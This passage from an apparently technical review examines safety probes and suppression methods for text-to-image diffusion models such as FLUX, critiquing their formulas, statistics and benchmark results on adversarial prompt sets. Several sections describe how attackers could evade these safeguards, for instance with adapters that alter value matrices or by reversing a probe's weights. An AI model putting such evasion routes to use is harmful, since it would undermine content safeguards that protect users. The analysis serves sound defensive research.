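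The weights also have no index for the denoising step. One set seems to serve all 28 steps, so it would have to work on both nearly pure noise and the almost finished picture. In the layer-by-layer experiments on Stable Diffusion, the researchers fitted a new probe for every step, and the early probes were much weaker than the later ones.

### Billions of possible weights

At the resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that Azam and colleagues use, FLUX has 4,096 image tokens and up to 512 text tokens. If a head has one weight for every pair of image token and text token, that makes

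4,096 × 512 = 2,097,152 weights per head,

and about 2.9 billion for 1,368 heads. The definitions in the paper also include the image-to-image part of the map. With that part, the total comes to nearly 26 billion.

The L1 penalty would set nearly all of these to zero. An L1-penalized regression normally has no more nonzero weights than training examples, so with 1,000 labelled pictures, each head would keep at most 1,000 of its 2.1 million image-to-text weights, or 0.05%. All the heads together would keep at most 1.4 million.

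However, some of the surviving weights may be there by chance. With ten unsafe and ten safe pictures, an attention entry unrelated to safety has a 1 in 184,756 chance of being higher for every unsafe picture than for every safe one. Among 2,097,152 irrelevant entries, that would produce about 11 such coincidences in every head. More examples make perfect coincidences rarer, but when there are far more inputs than examples, a weighted sum can usually still fit the training labels exactly, even if the labels are random. Only accuracy on new pictures would therefore show that the probe had learned something.

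Storage would be a problem too. At two bytes per number, the image-to-text maps take up 5.7 GB for one picture at one step, and about 160 TB for 1,000 pictures at all 28 steps. The researchers may have stored only some steps, or reduced the maps first. Averaging each map over the image positions, for example, would leave 512 inputs per head and about 700,000 in total. But the formulas don't include a reduction, and they multiply W entry by entry with the full map. Attention Head Vectors, a later method for FLUX, avoids the problem by using a compact summary of each head.

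### When a word moves

The weight for each pair of tokens is tied to a fixed position in the prompt and a fixed place in the picture, so reordering the words can change the score even if the picture stays the same.

Suppose a head has one important image patch, which shows a person, and the prompt is "nude on beach". With the image tokens left out, the patch has attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the three words. The probe has learned weights of 4 for the first word and −3 for the third, because the risky word mostly came first in its training prompts. The score is 3.2 − 0.3 = 2.9, which gives a probability of 0.95. If the prompt is instead "beach with nude", the patch's attention weight on "nude" is still 0.8, but "nude" is now the third word, so the score is 0.4 − 2.4 = −2 and the probability falls to 0.12.

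Real training prompts vary in word order, so the regression probably wouldn't learn such large weights for single positions. It would more likely learn small weights or rely on a signal that is more consistent across prompts. Image patches have the same problem, because the weight for the patch at row 20, column 30 stays the same whether that patch contains a body or sky. The training examples would have to include bodies in many places.

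In FLUX, a prompt of 12 tokens leaves 500 of the 512 text positions to padding, filler that makes all inputs equally long. *Padding Tone* (2025) notes that language models mask padding, while image models can use it like any other token, and identifies two situations in which they do. If the padding in FLUX takes on some of the prompt's meaning, a probe's weight at position 300 might work well, because that position holds padding for nearly every prompt. A weight at position 40 is less reliable. That position holds a word in long prompts and padding in short ones, so the weight could pick up the prompt's length instead of its content. If the unsafe training prompts were longer than the safe ones, the probe would then seem to detect unsafe content when it was detecting length.

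Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, found that the diffusion models they tested, including FLUX.1, concentrate attention near the boundary between text and image tokens and at the corners of the image. An L1 penalty favours inputs that vary over a wide range, because they need only small weights to affect the prediction. If attention at these positions varies a lot between images, the regression would tend to select them even if they have little to do with nudity. Standardising the inputs would remove this advantage, but the published formula doesn't include this step.

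Even a probe that could follow a word would miss some combinations of words. *SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another safety method that treats FLUX's heads separately, states that models of this type are especially vulnerable when several tokens produce an unsafe meaning together. A weighted sum of attention weights adds up the tokens' contributions, so it can't give two harmless words a high score only when they occur together, unless the network has already turned the combination into a recognisable attention pattern. The later layers may well do this.

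One could also find the relevant patches separately in each picture, so that the method doesn't depend on a body appearing in the same place as in the training pictures. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* reports that unsafe content emerges rapidly in certain patches during a start-up stage of sampling, and that those patches can be located accurately. Its method then restricts the flow of harmful information over them. It reports erase rates of 91% for generating images and 77% for editing them, which are again measures of suppression.

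### How the method changes the maps

At each denoising step, Azam and colleagues look for new maps φ that minimise

E(φ) + λ · R(φ) + (1/η) · D(φ‖Φ)

where Φ stands for the maps from the first run of the network. The three terms are:

- E, the coherence term: the squared distance between φ and a set of safe reference maps, added up over all heads.
- R, the safety term: the sum of the probe scores ⟨φ, W⟩. The constant λ sets its strength.
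- D, the proximity term: the Kullback–Leibler divergence between φ and Φ, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal. A small η makes it expensive to move away from Φ.

The reference maps are the least clear part of the method, because the researchers don't explain where they come from beyond calling them "readily available from the base model." This seems to mean that they run FLUX without the adapter on the same latent and prompt. That would take a third run of the network, which their description of a step doesn't mention. The coherence term would also partly undo the adapter, independently of the probe. An operator who can run FLUX without the adapter could generate the whole picture that way, although this would also lose any harmless changes the adapter makes, such as a drawing style.

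Azam and colleagues start at φ = Φ and repeat the following update five times:

φ ← Π[φ − 0.1 · ∇(E + λR)]

where ∇ is the gradient and Π turns each row back into positive weights that add up to 1. The proximity term has dropped out. The researchers say that starting from Φ and taking small steps keeps the maps close enough without it.

They also say that Π is a softmax, which can't be right if they apply it directly to attention weights. Consider a row of 4,608 weights in which one token has 0.8 and the others share the remaining 0.2. A softmax gives the first token about 0.0005 and each of the others about 0.0002, so a single update would erase the pattern even with a gradient of zero. Since the published pictures look fine, the code presumably does something else, and that choice strongly affects how much the probe contributes to the result.

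The program may update the logarithms of the weights. In that case, each update multiplies an attention weight by e to the power of −0.1 times its gradient, before rescaling the row. With λ = 1.5, five updates multiply it by about e^(−0.75w), where w is the probe's weight for that entry. If a patch has 0.3 on a risky word and w is 2, its attention to the word falls to about 0.09. For an entry that differs from the reference by 0.01, the coherence term changes the attention weight by only about 1%, so the probe would cause nearly all of the effect.

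Alternatively, the program could subtract the gradient from the attention weights and then move each row to the nearest valid distribution. The coherence term alone would then close 20% of the remaining gap to the reference maps in each update, or 67% of the original gap after five. The probe could still have a strong effect, because a probe weight of 1 subtracts 0.15 at every update from entries that average only 0.0002. But even with a probe that had learned nothing useful, the maps would move most of the way towards the reference. Setting λ to zero or shuffling the training labels could separate the two contributions, but the main text reports neither experiment.

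### The same push for every picture

The safety term does not determine whether a picture is unsafe, although Azam and colleagues label one stage in a diagram of the method as detecting unsafe patterns. R is linear in φ, so its gradient with respect to φ is W for every picture. An attention entry with a probe weight of 2 therefore receives the same push whether a user asks for a medical drawing or pornography, regardless of the total score.

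The effect can still differ between pictures. If the program works with logarithms, the push shrinks an attention weight by a fixed factor, so the weight changes little for a patch that hardly attends to a risky word. The researchers write that heads with strongly unsafe patterns receive a correction while benign heads stay nearly the same, and this may be what happens in practice.

A small change would make the gradient depend on the probe's estimate. If the method penalised −ln(1 − p), where p is a head's estimated probability of "unsafe", the gradient would be p · W. W would then be weighted 45 times as heavily for a head with p = 0.9 as for a head with p = 0.02. This would need well-calibrated probabilities, and therefore a bias term and a properly tested probe.

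The researchers do scale λ by a quantity they call the introspection ratio:

1 − ‖φ* − Φₛ‖ / ‖Φ − Φₛ‖

where φ* is the result of the five updates and Φₛ the safe reference. If the original maps are at a distance of 10 from the reference and the changed ones at a distance of 4, the ratio is 0.6. The definition is circular when used for scaling, because the ratio depends on φ*, which depends on λ.

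The reported values don't fit the definition either. A ratio near 1 is supposed to indicate strong correction, but the reported ratio is 0.25 for the strong setting and 0.5 for the light one. Scaling λ by these numbers would make the push weaker in the strong setting. Perhaps the reported ratio is the share of the distance remaining, so 0.25 would mean the maps had moved three quarters of the way. Anyone reproducing the method will need to check the code to settle this.

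### Fewer nude pictures

The table shows the percentage of pictures in which NudeNet detected exposed genitals, breasts or buttocks, and the percentage that Qwen-VL classified as unsafe. The researchers applied MCE and EraseAnything, which are concept-erasure methods, to the same adapted FLUX.

| Method | NudeNet, I2P | NudeNet, SneakyPrompt | Qwen-VL, I2P | Qwen-VL, SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
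| No safeguard | 56.3 | 81.5 | 8.1 | 60.0 |
| Modulation, light | 53.3 | 80.0 | 7.0 | 57.0 |
| Modulation, moderate | 45.5 | 78.0 | 4.0 | 53.0 |
| Modulation, strong | 39.6 | 70.5 | 1.7 | 48.0 |
| MCE | 47.2 | 72.5 | 9.0 | 57.0 |
| EraseAnything | 54.9 | 73.0 | 8.9 | 54.0 |
| ESD | 59.4 | 81.0 | 9.8 | 59.0 |

On I2P, NudeNet flags 30% fewer pictures under the strong setting and Qwen-VL flags 79% fewer, though the Qwen-VL count falls from only 75 to 16. These counts imply a total of about 930 pictures, but Azam and colleagues describe I2P as 4,500 prompts and say they generate four samples for each. The sexual category of I2P has 931 prompts, so the figures probably cover only that category, with one result per prompt.

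The two classifiers still disagree about many pictures after the intervention. If both rates refer to the same 930 pictures, NudeNet still detects exposed body parts in about 370 of them, while Qwen-VL flags 16. NudeNet may be raising many false alarms, or Qwen-VL may not be flagging nudity that it classifies as artistic. Either classifier can also misclassify damaged pictures, a problem that comes up with Detect-and-Guide. The breakdown by body part doesn't help much to explain the disagreement. For ESD, Qwen-VL's counts for genitals, breasts, buttocks and overall are all 91, which suggests that it labeled each picture as a whole rather than checking the parts separately.

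Results on SneakyPrompt are much less favourable. After the strong intervention, NudeNet still detects nudity in 70.5% of pictures, and Qwen-VL still rates almost half as unsafe. MCE does nearly as well, with a NudeNet rate of 72.5%. All the NudeNet rates for this benchmark are multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with a set of 200 pictures. If there were 200, the two methods differ by four pictures, which could easily be chance. The drop from 81.5% to 70.5% would be 22 pictures, which is probably a real effect.

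The method does better on MMA-Diffusion, another adversarial set. The researchers report that the "nudity removal rate" rises from 45.9% without a safeguard to 76.5%, compared with 59.5% for MCE. Because the rate is above zero even without a safeguard, it is presumably the share of pictures in which NudeNet finds no nudity. If so, the share with nudity falls from 54.1% to 23.5%, a far larger drop than on SneakyPrompt. It isn't clear why the results on the two adversarial sets differ so much, but the MMA-Diffusion prompts may produce attention patterns closer to those in the probe's training data.

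The intervention has hardly any effect on how well pictures match their prompts. On COCO captions, the CLIP score goes from 30.98 to 31.01. Since the safety term is applied equally strongly to every picture, this is mildly encouraging and suggests that ordinary scenes contain little of what the probe penalises. However, COCO captions are tame, and the researchers don't test borderline cases. On I2P, the score rises slightly, from 30.52 to 30.82. The researchers suggest this is because FLUX attends more to the harmless parts of the prompt once it attends less to the unsafe ones.

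### Other models and other harms

Azam and colleagues describe the method as independent of the model. Their numerical evidence is a test on SDXL with I2P prompts, where what appears to be the same removal rate rises from 43.0 to 93.0, a far greater improvement than on FLUX. But SDXL is a U-Net with maps of different shapes, so it can't use FLUX's probe weights. The researchers must have fitted new ones, so the result shows that the method works on a second architecture, not that a trained probe transfers. The safe reference used in this test is also unclear. If SDXL had no adapter, its maps would be identical to the base model's, and the introspection ratio would divide by zero.

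Introspective Attention Modulation shows before-and-after pictures from four FLUX models (FLUX.1-dev, Kontext, Schnell and Krea) and reports that no retraining was necessary. This is closer to a real test of transfer, since a probe trained on one variant could fit the others without changes. But a few chosen pictures can't show how often the method works.

The main text's evidence on violence, self-harm, illegal activity and shocking content is also only pictures, here for prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk. Each of these categories would need its own probe weights. Violence may be harder than nudity for a probe with fixed positions because it can involve almost any object or arrangement of people, but the pictures are not enough to show whether it is.

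The researchers also use images to explain the mechanism. In attention maps from blocks 5, 11 and 18, the unprotected model concentrates increasingly on unsafe tokens, while the modified one attends to the surroundings. Block 18 comes at or near the end of the first third of the network, although the researchers call it an output layer, because FLUX.1-dev has only 19 double-stream blocks (*Controllable Coupled Image Generation via Diffusion Models*, 2025). The maps therefore don't show what happens in the remaining two thirds.

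### Would the probe recognise another adapter?

Probing attention has an advantage over erasure when users can install adapters. Erasure changes the network's weights once, and the adapter then changes them again. A probe reads the values that the adapted network produces, so an adapter can't simply overwrite it. But the adapter can move those values away from anything in the probe's training data.

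How serious this is depends on which network produced the training maps, and Azam and colleagues don't say. If they recorded the maps in plain FLUX, the success on the adapted copy is good evidence that the unsafe patterns survive fine-tuning. If they used the adapted copy, the experiment doesn't test transfer. It would be worse if the safe examples came from plain FLUX and the unsafe ones from the adapted copy, because the probe could then learn to recognise the adapter itself and be of little use against a different one. The numerical results for FLUX involve only one adapter, so they don't show which of these cases applies. A better test would be to train the probe on maps from plain FLUX and measure its AUROC on several adapters.

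An attacker could also exploit the value vectors, which affect the attention output O = AV but not the probe's input, A. They could train an adapter that changes the value matrices but not the query or key matrices. In the first block, every patch would attend to the same tokens as before but receive different content from them. Later maps would change somewhat because their inputs would change, but the attacker could train the adapter to keep those changes small. A probe on attention outputs would be harder to evade in this way.

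Azam and colleagues think the learned representation limits what the method can cover. They see the SneakyPrompt results as a sign of this, and expect them to improve with a representation that better captures the links between text and image. They also warn that attackers could work out which attention patterns the probe detects and exploit its errors. Finally, the method assumes a trustworthy operator, because someone who gained control of the weights could use them to censor harmless pictures or, by reversing their signs, to make explicit ones more likely.

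## Comparing head-by-head attention with stored examples: Attention Head Vectors

Azam and colleagues' regression has a separate weight for every pair of positions in every attention map of FLUX. Zhang and colleagues instead reduce each head's map to one number per prompt token, without fitting any weights. They call a token's list of numbers its Attention Head Vector. Their method, AHV-D&S ("D&S" stands for detection and suppression), compares the vector of each token in a new prompt with stored examples of risky and harmless words. When a token is more similar to the risky examples, the method reduces the picture's attention to it.

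### One number per head

To build the vector for a token such as "nude", the researchers do the following:

1. Run FLUX and take one head's attention map.
2. Keep the column for "nude", which contains one weight for each of the 1,024 image patches.
3. Average the largest 5% of these weights, about 51 patches. The result is the head's sensitivity to the token.
4. Repeat this for all 24 heads in all 57 blocks, and list the 1,368 sensitivities in order.

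Attention Head Vectors average only the strongest patches because most concepts fill a small part of the picture. Suppose 60 patches attend to a word with weight 0.3 and the other 964 with weight 0.01. The average over the whole picture is 0.027, while the average over the top 5% (51 patches) is 0.3. This summary also avoids the main weakness of weights tied to fixed positions, because a word has its own vector wherever it appears in the prompt and the 51 patches can be anywhere in the picture.

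Most heads hardly respond to any given word. The researchers combined 100 object classes from ImageNet-mini, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 15 prompt templates written by Google's Gemini to make 1,500 prompts. On average, the most sensitive 5% of heads (about 68) accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity to the object's name. For "nude", the sensitive heads are mostly in blocks 6 to 27.

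Example pictures suggest that these few heads also control whether the image contains nudity. Zeroing the attention to the word "nude" in the most sensitive 5% of heads removed the nudity. It remained when the researchers zeroed that attention in the least sensitive 99%, so the other 1%, about 14 heads, were apparently enough to produce it.

The 78.2% figure doesn't show that heads specialise in particular concepts. The researchers ranked the heads separately for each prompt, so the figure would be just as high if the same 68 heads responded to every word.

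### Recognising objects by their names

A nearest-neighbour test gives better evidence that the vectors differ between concepts. It assigns each new vector to the class of the most similar training vector. With two thirds of the 1,500 vectors used for training, accuracy was 98.73%, compared with 1% for guessing. (An appendix gives 99.6% for what seems to be the same test.) Using only the 24 heads of a single block, accuracy was 90.2% for the best block and below 60% for several others, so the useful heads, though few, are spread over much of the network.

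The test is much easier than detecting unsafe content. The classes are objects, and the researchers specify which token is the object's name. All classes share the same 15 templates, so the classifier only has to recognise a word that it was already given in about ten similar sentences. Classifying the text encoder's own vector for that word might work equally well, but the researchers don't report this comparison.

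Accuracy was also highest at the first step, at close to 100%, and fell to about 94% by the last. Probes for depth, apparent gender and picture quality instead become more accurate as sampling proceeds. The researchers used the same random seed for all the prompts in their library, so at the first step the runs differed only in their text. The vector therefore seems to reflect a word in its context, as FLUX processes it, much more than what is forming in the image. That can still be valuable for safety, but it makes the detector more like a prompt filter than its place in the sampling loop suggests.

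### Nudity vectors compared with their own average

For nudity, Zhang and colleagues extracted vectors from 100 sexual prompts and averaged them into a stored vector, or prototype. They compared the same 100 vectors with this prototype and with 100 prototypes for harmless objects. The vectors were significantly more similar to the nudity prototype (p < 10⁻³⁰).

Each vector had helped to form the prototype, so some similarity was guaranteed. Even if the 100 vectors had nothing in common with each other or with the objects, each would have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with its own group's average and 0 with the safe prototypes. The real vectors are probably much more alike than that, so the distortion should be small, but testing on new prompts would have avoided it.

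More importantly, the researchers compared each nudity vector with all 100 safe prototypes, while the detector uses only the closest one. A vector with a similarity of 0.90 to the nudity prototype and 0.60 to a typical safe prototype would look well separated, but the detector would still classify it as safe if its similarity to a single safe prototype were 0.92. A tiny p-value does not measure how often this happens.

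### Calculating the risk score

The detector in the suppression experiments uses a smaller sample than the similarity test. Its prototype for sexual content is the average of the vectors for the risky words in only 10 prompts. Each of the 100 safe prototypes is the average of 15 vectors for one object.

Before sampling, the method runs FLUX once to get a starting vector for every token in the prompt. It then updates each vector during sampling with a running average:

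V ← 0.2 · (new sensitivities) + 0.8 · V

Suppose FLUX had only three heads. A word starts with the vector (0.30, 0.10, 0.10), and the next step gives (0.20, 0.20, 0.10). The updated vector is (0.28, 0.12, 0.10).

The risk score is the similarity to a risky prototype minus the similarity to the closest safe one. If there are several risky prototypes, the method uses the one with the highest score:

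score = maxᵢ [cos(V, rᵢ) − maxⱼ cos(V, sⱼ)]

Here rᵢ and sⱼ are the risky and safe prototypes, and cos is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. In the example, the nudity prototype is (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the "dog" prototype is (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and the "chair" prototype is (0.1, 0.1, 0.4). The word's similarities to them are 0.99, 0.63 and 0.59, so its score is about 0.35. Because this is above zero, the method treats the word as risky.

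It then subtracts 50 times the score from the word's comparison score with each image patch, before the softmax. A score of 0.35 makes the word's attention weight tens of millions of times smaller relative to the other tokens, and even a score of 0.05 makes it about 12 times smaller. So for most words, it matters mainly whether the score is above zero. The method does this only in the early and middle part of sampling, while the noise level is between 1,000 and 400 on a scale that ends at 0.

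The running average contributes very little. When the researchers never updated the starting vectors, 43.2% of the sexual content remained, compared with 45.9% with the standard setting and 49.5% when they used only the newest sensitivities. These differences are small, but they fit the finding that the first step is the most informative. An operator who wanted only an alarm could therefore run the check before sampling begins. On the researchers' hardware, the preliminary run takes 0.9 seconds and the comparison with the prototypes takes 0.1 seconds. The full method takes 8.2 seconds per picture, compared with 5.8 for FLUX alone.

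### Averages instead of fitted weights

The nearest-example rule is closer to a linear probe than it looks. With one risky prototype r and one safe prototype s, a token counts as risky exactly when

V · (r/|r| − s/|s|) > 0

where |r| and |s| are the lengths of the prototypes. This is a weighted sum with a threshold of zero. For nudity against "dog" in the example, the weights are 0.71, −0.71 and 0. With 100 safe prototypes there are 100 such sums, and a token has to score above zero on all of them.

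Logistic regression learns its weights from labelled examples of both classes, while this method computes them directly from the averages. That is why 10 risky prompts can be enough, whereas a regression with 1,368 inputs could fit so few examples by coincidence. To add a concept, the operator only has to run a few prompts that name it, average the vectors of the relevant words and store the result. Logistic regression would require collecting labelled data and fitting a new probe.

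However, averages don't show how reliable each head is. Suppose one head's sensitivity averages 0.30 for risky words and 0.20 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in both groups. Another averages 0.05 and 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The second separates the groups by four standard deviations and the first by half of one. Logistic regression would rely mostly on the second head, but the cosine rule gives more weight to the first because its numbers are larger. Researchers have studied whether fitted weights also do better on unfamiliar data, but mostly in language models.

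Adding concepts can also change harmless images. With one prototype for sexual content, the pictures for harmless COCO captions differed from FLUX's originals by 0.07 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that is zero for identical pictures. With four prototypes for other harms, the difference was 0.12. Each added risky prototype makes harmless words more likely to trigger the method. Safe prototypes make any alarm less likely, so adding "swimsuit" to the safe examples should reduce false alarms on beach scenes but might also let more nudity through.

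### How much unsafe content remains

Zhang and colleagues compare their method with six others, mostly concept-erasure methods that they adapted to FLUX. For the adversarial sets, they also try a filter that blocks prompts containing words from a list. The table shows the risk rate in percent, so 100 would mean that a method removed nothing.

| Prompts | AHV-D&S | Best of the six other methods | Keyword filter |
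|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual prompts | 45.9 | 61.3 | – |
| Blood | 33.4 | 75.2 | – |
| Horror | 52.3 | 82.4 | – |
| Weapons | 35.2 | 83.5 | – |
| Drugs | 22.7 | 78.3 | – |
| I2P | 40.9 | 50.7 | 97.1 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 69.2 | 97.3 | 32.2 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 28.3 | 36.1 | 100.0 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 59.1 | 61.8 | 96.2 |

On explicit sexual prompts, AHV-D&S's lead over EraseAnything, the best of the other methods, is weaker than it seems. The researchers define the risk rate as the proportion of risky images, but all the percentages for these prompts fit a total of 111 NudeNet detections, and one image can contain several. On that basis, the rates of 45.9% for AHV-D&S and 61.3% for EraseAnything correspond to 51 and 68 detections. Bellies account for nine of the difference of 17. For breasts and buttocks together, AHV-D&S has 24 detections and EraseAnything has 30, compared with 62 for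 unprotected FLUX.

Human ratings provide better support. Three people rated the pictures from 1 (no sexual content) to 5 (explicit content). The average was 3.70 for FLUX, 2.84 for EraseAnything and 2.39 for AHV-D&S, and the raters agreed well.

The leads on the four other harms are much larger. Blood, weapons and drugs are concrete things that prompts often name, which should suit a detector that works word by word. Horror depends more on the mood of the whole scene and has the highest remaining rate of unsafe pictures of the four. But the researchers derived the risky examples for these categories from T2I-RiskyPrompt, which also supplied the test prompts and the classifier for counting unsafe pictures. They don't say whether they kept the example prompts out of the test.

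To test suppression of copyrighted styles, the researchers explicitly used the same 20 prompts per artist from which they had built that artist's prototype. The five artists included Picasso and Van Gogh. The method balanced removing one style with preserving the others better than competing methods did, but the experiment didn't test the stored vectors on new prompts.

None of the results in the table measures detection directly. Zhang and colleagues report neither an AUROC for the risk score nor the share of harmless prompts that contain a flagged token. The small changes to COCO pictures suggest that false alarms there are rare or have little effect. Ordinary pictures of people would be a harder test, because in one of the paper's examples the method flagged "body" and "skin", words that also appear in medical and cosmetic prompts. The safe prototypes come from object classes, so they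 may include few close matches for such words.

### When no single word is risky

Each ambiguous word in an adversarial prompt may be slightly closer to a safe prototype than to the risky one, and the basic rule then suppresses none of them.

Zhang and colleagues respond by lowering the threshold in selected heads. For each head, they subtract its average sensitivity to the safe concepts from its sensitivity to the risky one. If the difference is positive, they reduce the weight of the safe similarity by that amount. Otherwise, they leave it unchanged. For example, a word with a similarity of 0.80 to the nudity prototype and 0.84 to the closest safe one has a basic score of −0.04. In a head with a difference of 0.1, the score becomes 0.80 − 0.9 · 0.84 = 0.044, and the method cuts the word's attention weight in that head to about a ninth.

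This adjustment strengthens the suppression. It lowered the risk rate for sexual content from 77.5% to 63.1% at a suppression strength of 30, and from 56.8% to 29.7% at a strength of 300.

Like the regression on attention maps, however, the method relies on the network to combine the words, in this case by changing the vector of "skin" when the surrounding words suggest nudity. If the network hasn't done this before the method compares the vectors, the adjustment makes every use of "skin" equally suspicious. In a head with a difference of 0.1, any word triggers suppression if its similarity to the risky prototype is more than 90% of its highest safe similarity. Sensitivities are never negative, so even unrelated words may have fairly similar vectors.

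The adversarial results suggest that the method can detect at least some disguised requests. The keyword filter had no effect on MMA-Diffusion, while AHV-D&S left 28.3% of the unsafe content. Its lead over the other methods is small on UnlearnDiffAtk, where it left 59.1%.

On Ring-A-Bell, the keyword filter was far better, leaving 32.2% compared with 69.2%. The researchers explain that most methods can't fully suppress these prompts because they string together explicit risky terms with little harmless context. Explicit words should be the easiest to detect, so the problem here seems to be suppression. After the method cuts attention to several risky words, other words or the patches may still carry the same idea. Refusing the whole request when a token's score is high might work better, but the researchers didn't test this. The comparison also used only 80 prompts.

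### New stored vectors for Qwen-Image

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen-Image, another diffusion transformer, and describe the result as evidence that it transfers. The risk rate for sexual content fell to 38.0%. The percentages are consistent with detections falling from 92 to 35 overall, and from 51 to 14 for breasts, genitals and buttocks. They tested no other method on this model.

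They don't say whether they rebuilt the stored vectors, but they almost certainly did. Each number in a vector belongs to one head of FLUX, and training gives the heads of another model different functions. Even if both models had the same number of heads, the tenth head of block 12 in FLUX would have no special connection to the head in the same position in Qwen-Image. Only the procedure seems to have transferred, as in Azam and colleagues' test on SDXL.

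Rebuilding takes little work, though. It requires 1,500 prompts for the safe examples and 10 for the sexual ones, and nobody has to label any pictures. At FLUX's speed of 5.8 seconds per picture, generating them takes less than two and a half hours on a single graphics processor, not counting the time needed to record the attention. An operator who changes models often may find this more useful than a detector that transfers imperfectly.

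### Unsafe directions inside single heads: SafeRoPE

In SafeRoPE, Yang and colleagues also find that a limited set of FLUX's heads responds to unsafe content, but they use the query and key vectors instead of the attention weights. An Attention Head Vector contains one number per head, so it can't distinguish two words that attract equally strong attention for different reasons, even though the query and key vectors may differ.

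The researchers first generated prompts by combining an explicit subject with a style modifier and a sentence template. They observed that a phrase such as "nude girl" rarely produces an unsafe picture in FLUX by itself, and that modifiers and context make one much more likely. Even so, they treat the subject as the main trigger and collect only the vectors of its tokens. For each head, singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of these vectors, which together form the head's unsafe subspace. The risk score of a new vector q is the share of its squared length that lies in this subspace:

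risk = |Pq|² / |q|²

where P projects q onto the subspace. If vectors had only two dimensions and the first were the unsafe direction, (3, 1) would score 9/10 and (1, 3) would score 1/10. The vector (−3, 1) would also score 9/10, since squaring removes the sign, so this isn't a linear probe.

A subspace calculated only from unsafe vectors may represent something that all vectors in that head have in common. Yang and colleagues therefore check each head against safe prompts. They keep a head only if the share of vectors scoring above 0.7 is at least 50 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, so a head with shares of 60% and 10% would just qualify. If a score above 0.7 counts as a detection, this difference is recall minus the false-positive rate. The 50-point minimum is one of the few explicit requirements for detection in this literature, although Yang and colleagues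 use it to select heads and don't report the difference for new prompts.

SafeRoPE then rotates the unsafe part of the query and key vectors, using larger rotations for higher risk scores. FLUX already uses rotations to encode the position of each image patch. According to *FreeFlux* (2025), FLUX gives all text tokens a position of zero, so it normally doesn't rotate their vectors. SafeRoPE trains its additional rotations to change FLUX's output as much as possible on unsafe prompts while preserving it on COCO captions.

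On the researchers' own prompts, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 38.8% to 15.4%, compared with 18.6% for ESD, the best of the other methods. But the training prompts came from the same set, and the main text doesn't describe a train-test split. On 854 prompts from I2P, the share fell from 10.3% to 7.0%, or about 28 fewer pictures.

Random rotations, which serve as a control, lowered the share for blood from 68.1% to 26.0%, while the learned rotations lowered it to 15.5%. Disturbing these vectors in any direction is apparently enough to remove much of the blood. For nudity, random rotations lowered the share only from 38.8% to 35.2%, so the learned rotations matter much more there.

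Yang and colleagues also tested whether rotations learned on FLUX.1-dev would work without retraining on FLUX.1-schnell, a faster model distilled from the same parent. They presumably transferred the subspaces too, since each rotation is defined within one. The transferred rotations reduced nudity on the researchers' own prompts from 41.9% to 23.6%, compared with 14.6% after training on schnell. For blood, the transferred version did nearly as well as the retrained one (16.4% versus 13.7%). For Van Gogh's style, it hardly worked, lowering the rate from 41.1% to 39.7%, while retraining lowered it to 24.6%.

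## Classifying from early cross-attention features: Wukong

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, by Liu, Zhang and Long, presents a detector meant to predict whether the finished picture will be unsafe. An Attention Head Vector, by contrast, treats the word "nude" as risky whether or not the picture shows anyone naked. Wukong normally interrupts Stable Diffusion at step 10 and classifies the features about to enter the U-Net's last cross-attention layer. Its training labels come from finished pictures, with a separate label for every random seed. Wukong as a whole isn't a linear probe, but several of its parts are linear.

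### Seven harm words as queries

In ordinary cross-attention, image patches supply the queries and prompt tokens supply the keys. Wukong reuses the layer's own weights for both, but swaps the roles:

1. The text encoder turns seven words into vectors: "illegal", "hate", "violence", "sexual", "wound" (for self-harm), "harassment" and "shocking".
2. The layer's frozen key matrix turns these vectors into seven queries.
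3. The image model runs normally for nine steps, and in the tenth it runs as far as the last cross-attention layer.
4. The layer's frozen query matrix turns the features of each image patch into a key.
5. Wukong compares each harm word with each patch. A softmax turns each word's comparison scores into weights that add up to 1 over the picture.
6. A new value matrix transforms the patch features, and Wukong averages the results using each word's weights. This leaves one vector per harm.
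7. A small neural network turns each vector into a probability.
8. If the highest of the seven probabilities is above 0.5, generation stops.

The comparison scores are the same as those the layer would compute if a user typed the seven words as a prompt, because the dot product of a query and a key doesn't depend on their order. Wukong therefore needs no training to get a rough map of where "sexual" or "violence" fits the picture.

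But the softmax runs over patches instead of words, so each word's weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the picture matches it. Suppose a picture has only three patches. If their scores for "violence" are 3, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. If the scores are all equal, each patch gets a third, whether the scores are 3 or −3. The weights show which part of the picture is the most violent, but how violent it is has to come from the value vectors.

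The paper isn't entirely clear about whether the value matrix is trained. The method section describes it as trainable, but a later discussion lists only the layers after it as trainable and suggests computing the averaged vectors in advance, which would work only if the matrix stayed fixed. The code is public, so anyone reproducing the method can check.

### What the nonlinear part adds

Each of the seven vectors is a weighted sum of image features. The attention weights also depend on those features, through the softmax, so even this stage isn't fully linear. The network that follows normalises each vector, passes it through a feed-forward network and normalises it again before the final layers compute a score.

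Wukong tested versions of its classifier with one component missing. Accuracy fell most without the feed-forward network. Replacing attention with a plain average over the patches also lowered accuracy, as did training on a single safe-or-unsafe label instead of seven categories. The version without the feed-forward network is the closest to a linear probe, so a weighted sum of these features probably misses something. However, Wukong didn't combine plain averaging with a linear classifier, so the comparison includes no true linear probe.

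A linear classifier does very well with other features. Most samplers run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it, and amplify the difference. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the difference between the two runs' activations at one block at steps 5, 10 and 15. They summarise each channel by its mean and root mean square over all image positions, and fit a logistic regression to these values. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it catches 94.5% of unsafe prompts on average across five image models, compared with 81.0% for Wukong.

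The root mean square is a nonlinear summary. Using only the means makes the score a true weighted sum of activation differences, and the figure is then 85.9%, still above Wukong's. On the full set of summaries, logistic regression also beat a small neural network on average. Wukong's feed-forward network may therefore be compensating for the choice of features.

### A label for every seed

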